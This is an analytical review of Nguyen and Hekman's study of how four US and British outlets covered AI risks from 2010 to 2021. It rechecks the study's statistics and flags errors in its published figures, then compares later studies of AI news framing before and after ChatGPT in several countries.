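On the sentiment score, where higher means more positive, Gizmodo averaged 0.32, Wired 0.08, the Guardian −0.02 and the New York Times −0.15. Nguyen and Hekman tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between outlets with the variation among articles within each outlet. The result, F(3, 3162) = 37.89, makes chance a very poor explanation. But with thousands of articles even small differences pass such a test. The share of the variation that the outlet accounts for follows from the same figures:

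η² = (3 × 37.89) / (3 × 37.89 + 3,162) ≈ 0.035

The outlet explains about 3.5% of the variation in tone, so knowing where an article appeared is of little help in predicting how positive it is.

Nguyen and Hekman interpret the averages as showing that mainstream outlets are more critical than technology outlets, and suggest that the left-leaning politics of the Guardian and the New York Times may explain the difference. I am not convinced that the outlets divide this way, because Wired's average is closer to the Guardian's than to Gizmodo's. With only four outlets, it is also hard to separate the effect of politics from that of subject matter. A site that reviews many gadgets will use more cheerful words than a newspaper that covers trade disputes, whatever its politics.

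The claim that coverage became "more critical over time" rests on two yearly trends, more frequent references to risks and a more negative tone. The authors chart both trends but report no statistical test of either. Two less interesting reasons could also explain the increase in risk references.

One is article length, which grew from an average of 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020. A longer article has more chances to contain a phrase from the dictionary. If a search found some risk in 20% of the shorter articles, and journalists kept using the phrases at the same rate per word, it would find that risk in about 27% of the longer ones (1 − 0.8^1.39).

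The other explanation is the change in subjects. Governance stories mention more than twice as many risks as non-political ones, so as their share of the news grows, the average number of risks per story rises even if no journalist becomes more critical of, for instance, medical AI. This differs from a change in journalists' attitudes, though one could still call it more critical coverage, since editors chose to run the governance stories. Telling the two changes apart would require comparing years within each frame.

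Fast and Horvitz also give some reason for caution about tone. They had people judge whether each paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic about the future of AI, which they say ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture. Optimistic articles in the New York Times outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds increased after 2009. Their data end in 2016, before governance stories became common, so their findings are compatible with a later turn towards criticism.

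### Who wrote the coverage

The corpus has 1,098 authors, a clear majority of them men, including journalists, technologists, academics and people from government. They wrote fewer than three articles each on average, but a few specialists, whom Nguyen and Hekman call "A.I. alpha journalists", wrote far more. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times, roughly one in six of the articles from those two outlets. Tom Simonite at Wired and George Dvorsky at Gizmodo were also very productive. The Guardian spread the work more evenly, and only a few of its writers, such as Alex Hern and Ian Sample, wrote more than 20 articles each.

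Many writers worked for more than one of the American outlets, especially Wired and the New York Times, but only a handful wrote for both the Guardian and an American outlet. Nguyen and Hekman take this as a sign that Britain has its own set of AI experts and that local journalistic cultures matter even for a global subject.

Their results therefore only half confirm their expectation that a fairly small group writes most of the coverage. They do not report what share of the stories the ten or twenty most productive writers account for, which would test this directly. They also do not compare AI with another specialist subject. Most newspapers have a few people who write most of the stories about climate or medicine, so a few dominant names may reflect how newsrooms divide up work more than anything specific to AI.

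### Errors in the published figures

The article contains several numerical errors. It reports that 1,761 articles, or 54.9%, mention a data risk, but 1,761 is 56.8% of the corpus. The correct number may be 1,701, which is 54.9%. Either way, more than half of the articles mention a data risk. A chart shows how common each of the four risks is among those articles. Its figures don't quite match the counts with either total, but they put the risks in the same order as the counts do.

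Information disorder comes up in 42 of the 691 Robots in Culture articles. That is 6.1%, as in the table above, but the paper prints 15.1%. The printed figure is probably 42 as a share of all 279 articles that mention information disorder, which does come to 15.1%. It makes fake news look more than twice as common in cultural stories as it was.

The test of tone implies a sample of 3,166 articles, 68 more than the corpus contains. Recalculating it from the published averages, spreads and outlet sizes gives an F of about 25.5 instead of 37.89, with the outlet explaining 2.4% of the variation in tone. The outlets still differ by more than chance would produce, but by even less than the published test suggests.

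## How have other researchers used the article, and do its findings still hold?

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had recorded 125 citations of the article by April 2026. Researchers have cited it as evidence that news coverage of AI became more critical, and as a precedent for studying such coverage by computer. Later studies give some support to its claim about risk, especially for English-language news after ChatGPT came out. Their findings differ on whether the coverage is negative overall, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured tone.

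### What do researchers cite it for?

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) cites the article as evidence that news coverage of AI has become more critical since 2010, which is what Nguyen and Hekman concluded. It also cites the article for the claim that English-language media before ChatGPT mostly framed AI in terms of its benefits. Nguyen and Hekman counted references to risks but not to benefits, so their numbers cannot support that claim. This overstatement is a little surprising because Nguyen co-wrote both papers.

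Allaham and colleagues cite the article to support the claim that journalists have biases about which AI stories to cover and how. That is fair if "bias" just means selectivity. Nguyen and Hekman showed that outlets stress different things, but had no independent measure of how much attention each risk deserved. Allaham and colleagues also list the article as a comparison of the United States and Britain, which is generous because the Guardian was its only British outlet.

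Two later papers describe the article's method in opposite ways. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, include it among studies that they say combine computation, especially topic modelling, with in-depth qualitative analysis. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, object that it does not go beyond word frequencies and adds no qualitative investigation. Their description is more accurate, because the article used k-means and people read the news stories only to build the risk dictionary and check the results. But Ryazanov and colleagues wrongly list it among studies that draw mainly on the New York Times, which supplied the fewest articles of the four outlets.

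### Nguyen's closer look at data risks

A year later, Nguyen's *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data and AI* (2023) added the qualitative reading that the article lacked. Itrepeated the same four outlets and the same four risks, and added "big data" to the search terms. The corpus has 5,423 articles from 2010 to 2021, each with a search term in the headline or at least three times in the text. Nguyen sorted them with a topic model, searched them for risk phrases, and then closely read 400 of them, 100 for each risk.

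The mix of outlets is very different from the earlier study's. The New York Times supplies 57% of this corpus and the Guardian 5%. Using a stricter rule for including articles, Nguyen found 2,229 New York Times articles about AI, compared with 454 in the earlier study, and only 111 Guardian articles, compared with 1,249. The paper does not explain the difference, but the searches must have worked differently, which makes the two studies a useful check on each other.

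Some results still hold after the change. Of the AI articles, 47% mention a data risk, down slightly from more than half, and information disorder is again the least common of the four risks. But data bias's lead over surveillance nearly disappears, with 777 articles to 764. The number of articles peaks in 2021 instead of 2018, while in the three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues tracked, it peaked in 2019. The downturn that Nguyen and Hekman tentatively explained as a hype cycle therefore starts in a different year in each corpus.

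References to data risks also rose in this corpus, but they began to fall in 2020. A drop in AI coverage cannot explain why they began to fall then if the number of articles was still growing until 2021. The description "more critical over time" may therefore fit the 2010s better than the years just before ChatGPT.

Nguyen also reports that in about 15% of cases, the risk phrase the dictionary found had no direct connection with big data or AI. If the dictionary in the earlier study was about as accurate, that study's counts are somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to change its main findings.

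The close reading shows that a "reference to a risk" can be slight or vague. Many articles mention privacy only in passing, and even those about privacy scandals are often vague about how the data collection harms anyone. The most concrete harms they name for ordinary users are usually manipulation on social media and targeted advertising. Articles on information disorder tend to call it a threat to democracy but give little information on whether fake news changes how people vote.

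Coverage of data bias is more specific. Nguyen found articles about systems that work badly for some groups, hiring software that repeats old prejudices, police databases that overrepresent minorities, and systems that give people insulting or false labels. Coverage of cybersecurity sometimes includes practical advice, such as using a password manager. Nguyen concludes that reporting gradually became more critical but is not generally more negative than positive, because many articles present both benefits and downsides.

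### The last year before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues studied news coverage from a period that begins almost exactly when Nguyen and Hekman's ends. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

This overall result depends on The Wall Street Journal, which published 100 of the articles. Of those, 58% stressed benefits. In the other two newspapers combined, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%. The New York Times, the only outlet in both studies, leaned slightly towards costs (43% to 38%), which is consistent with its being the most negative of the four outlets in the earlier study. Nguyen and Hekman had no business newspaper in their corpus, and might well have found more positive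 coverage if they had included one.

The students also recorded whom each article quoted, which Nguyen and Hekman did not. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. The choice of story may explain part of this difference, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. Still, the difference is much larger than the one between newspapers.

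The four data risks rank in the same order as in the earlier study, although people did the coding this time. Bias and inequality appeared in 25% of articles, surveillance or privacy in 20%, crime, war and security in 10%, and fake news in 9%. But the most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough, which none of the four data risks covers. Articles that expressed disappointment with AI outnumbered those that hyped it, though most articles did neither.

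A larger study of roughly the same period shows how much the method matters. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven coders recorded each interpretation of AI and whether it was for or against the technology. The researchers then analysed the coverage again with a topic model that also estimates sentiment.

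Progress, meaning AI's practical usefulness or its concrete dangers, was the most common frame under both methods. But the human coders classified most statements in this frame as favourable, while the model classified most as unfavourable. The same happened with the economic frame. Zai and colleagues attributed this difference to the model's reliance on the sentiment of word combinations without their context.

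The tone score that Nguyen and Hekman used has a similar weakness, which makes their finding of a more negative tone less certain.

### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that ChatGPT changed the coverage. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before and after its release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. To detect talk of danger, they used semantic frames, which are much narrower than news frames. A semantic frame is the standard situation that a word brings to mind. The verb "warn", for example, implies someone who gives a warning and something they warn about.

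The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, but the average number of mentions of AI per article also rose, from 8.8 to 11.8. If each mention had been as likely as before to come with talk of danger, the extra mentions alone would have raised the share to roughly 47% (1 − 0.623^1.34). Nguyen and Hekman's yearly risk counts have the same weakness.

Two other results do not depend on length. Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19% of all semantic frames in sentences about AI. The researchers also had two people read 400 sentences that contained such frames. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from afterwards. The earlier sentences more often presented AI as protection against a danger or took no clear side.

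Some of the change may come from a different mix of publishers, since only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before the release and coverage on the Indian sites grew about tenfold. The sample also leaves out subscription sites such as the New York Times. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which found these newspapers more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. However, this finding compares the newspapers with a reputation for hype rather than with their own earlier coverage.

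### Chile and the Spanish-language press

In Chile, the trend may have been the opposite. In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,466 articles with AI in the headline, published by six news outlets up to October 2024. They compared the three largest topics before and after the start of 2023 and counted words associated with emotions. The replacement of workers and laws against AI risks were among the largest topics before 2023, while medical advances and what they call "unquestioned AI progress" were among the largest from 2023 onwards. They describe this as a move from concern to optimism.

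Bucchi and colleagues' own results are more mixed than that. The largest topic before ChatGPT, AI and human identity, was rather joyful. The largest topic afterwards, generative AI and the limits of knowledge, had more sadness and anger and less trust than the other main topics of its period. That topic and medical advances together made up 77% of the later articles, which leaves at most 23% for "unquestioned AI progress". The emotion words can also mislead. The medical articles scored fairly high on anger and disgust, which Bucchi and colleagues attribute to how many degenerative diseases the articles mention.

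Another team, Valderrama and colleagues, studied four Chilean newspapers from 2008 to 2023. Bucchi and colleagues report that this team found that industry hype continued to dominate, with some criticism emerging in recent years. Bucchi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the choice of outlets and search terms. If so, studies of the same country can find either emerging criticism or growing optimism, depending on the sample.

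Paganoni and Becerra compared 836 articles from 12 English-language newspapers with 826 from nine Spanish-language news sources in Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain, mostly from 2020 to 2024. Their results show which of the 2022 study's findings may be specific to the English-language press, though they did not measure whether tone changed. Surveillance was much more prominent in the English articles, and only those had a topic on the rivalry between the United States and China. The Spanish articles paid more attention to European regulation, education and jobs. A Spanish-language version of the 2022 study might have had no China frame and a much larger labour frame.

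### Country, period or measure?

| Study | News sources | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | Four US and British outlets | 2010 to May 2021 | Risk phrases, automated tone score | More risk references, more negative tone |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | Human coding | Benefits 46%, costs 37% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries | November 2020 to November 2022 | Human and automated coding | Favourable by hand, more negative by computer |
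| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free English-language sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Semantic frames, human coding of sentences | More talk of danger after ChatGPT |
| Bucchi and colleagues | Six Chilean outlets | Up to October 2024 | Topics and emotion words | More optimistic after ChatGPT |

The effect of the measure is the best established, because Zai and colleagues got opposite answers from the same coverage by using different measures. It may also explain why researchers disagree about the years that Nguyen and Hekman studied. *A model of frame categories for analyzing media discourse of emerging technologies* reports that Chuan and colleagues found American coverage became more negative between 2009 and 2018. Korneeva and colleagues found that sentiment became more positive in a larger sample of British and American news from 1980 to 2020. Both results could be right, since the second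 sample starts nearly thirty years earlier.

News coverage of AI probably varies by country too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis that found almost no talk of risk in Chinese state-aligned media. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which cites both the 2022 article and Nguyen's follow-up, describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news narratives. Neither point contradicts Nguyen and Hekman, but both are reasons not to treat their four outlets as representative of the media in general.

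The trend Nguyen and Hekman found holds up better for risk than for tone. American and British journalists mentioned the harms of AI more often over the 2010s, and English-language news sites did so again after ChatGPT's release. Whether the articles also became more negative about AI is much less certain, and people who read them tend to rate them as more favourable to AI than computers do.

### Which risks does the press cover now?

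Allaham and colleagues made the broadest count of risks after ChatGPT. They used a language model to summarise the harms in 12,385 articles and assign each harm to one of their seven categories. The articles came from six countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the share of articles that mention each category, for the two countries that Nguyen and Hekman also covered.

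| Risk category | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% |

The largest American category includes inequality and economic harm, and the 2022 dictionary had no phrases for either. Discrimination, the most common risk in the earlier study, comes third in both countries. Privacy and security was the second least common category across the whole sample. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, because Allaham and colleagues count cyber-attacks and disinformation campaigns as malicious use. Even so, anyone who used only the four data risks today would miss much of what journalists write about.

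Extinction and loss of control fall under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots with weak safeguards. Among the American articles in this category, those from right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that could cause mass harm or escape human control, while those from left-leaning outlets concentrated on unreliable systems. The category's 20.0% share of American articles is therefore a poor measure of how often Americans read about extinction.

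Other studies suggest that coverage of AI as an existential risk grew quickly. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of their 208 articles from the year before ChatGPT mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Paganoni and Becerra found that possible human extinction was part of a major narrative in both English and Spanish. They say the debate gained prominence with the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training powerful AI systems. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a proposal to sort AI news into four narratives, including existential risk.

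Of the corpora above with stated dates, the most recent end in October 2024, so none covers press reporting on AI in the two years since.

### Do readers learn from AI news?

Nguyen and Hekman hoped that critical reporting would help people understand and question data-driven systems. There is reasonable evidence that news can change what people think of a technology. Bucchi and colleagues cite experiments in which the framing of an issue changed people's attitudes and emotions, and a review of long-term studies that found such effects can last. How long they last depends heavily on whether people also see competing frames. This matters for AI because the same reader may see an enthusiastic product review and a story about biased software on the same day.

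Surveys are harder to interpret. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* links differences in European media framing to differences in public opinion, and Chilean surveys show optimism about AI growing over roughly the same period that Bucchi and colleagues find it growing in the press. In both cases, the public may influence journalists as much as journalists influence the public. Chile also has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, so many Chileans may have formed their opinion of AI by using a chatbot.

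All of this evidence concerns attitudes. Nguyen's fuller definition of critical data literacy, in the 2023 study, also includes knowing how organisations gain power from data and how to protect yourself. AI news may not teach much of this, since the close reading found that many articles the computer counted as mentioning a risk did little to explain it. Nguyen thinks the most useful articles explain a concrete harm and what readers or lawmakers can do about it, but concedes that not everyone who reads critical news will become more critical.
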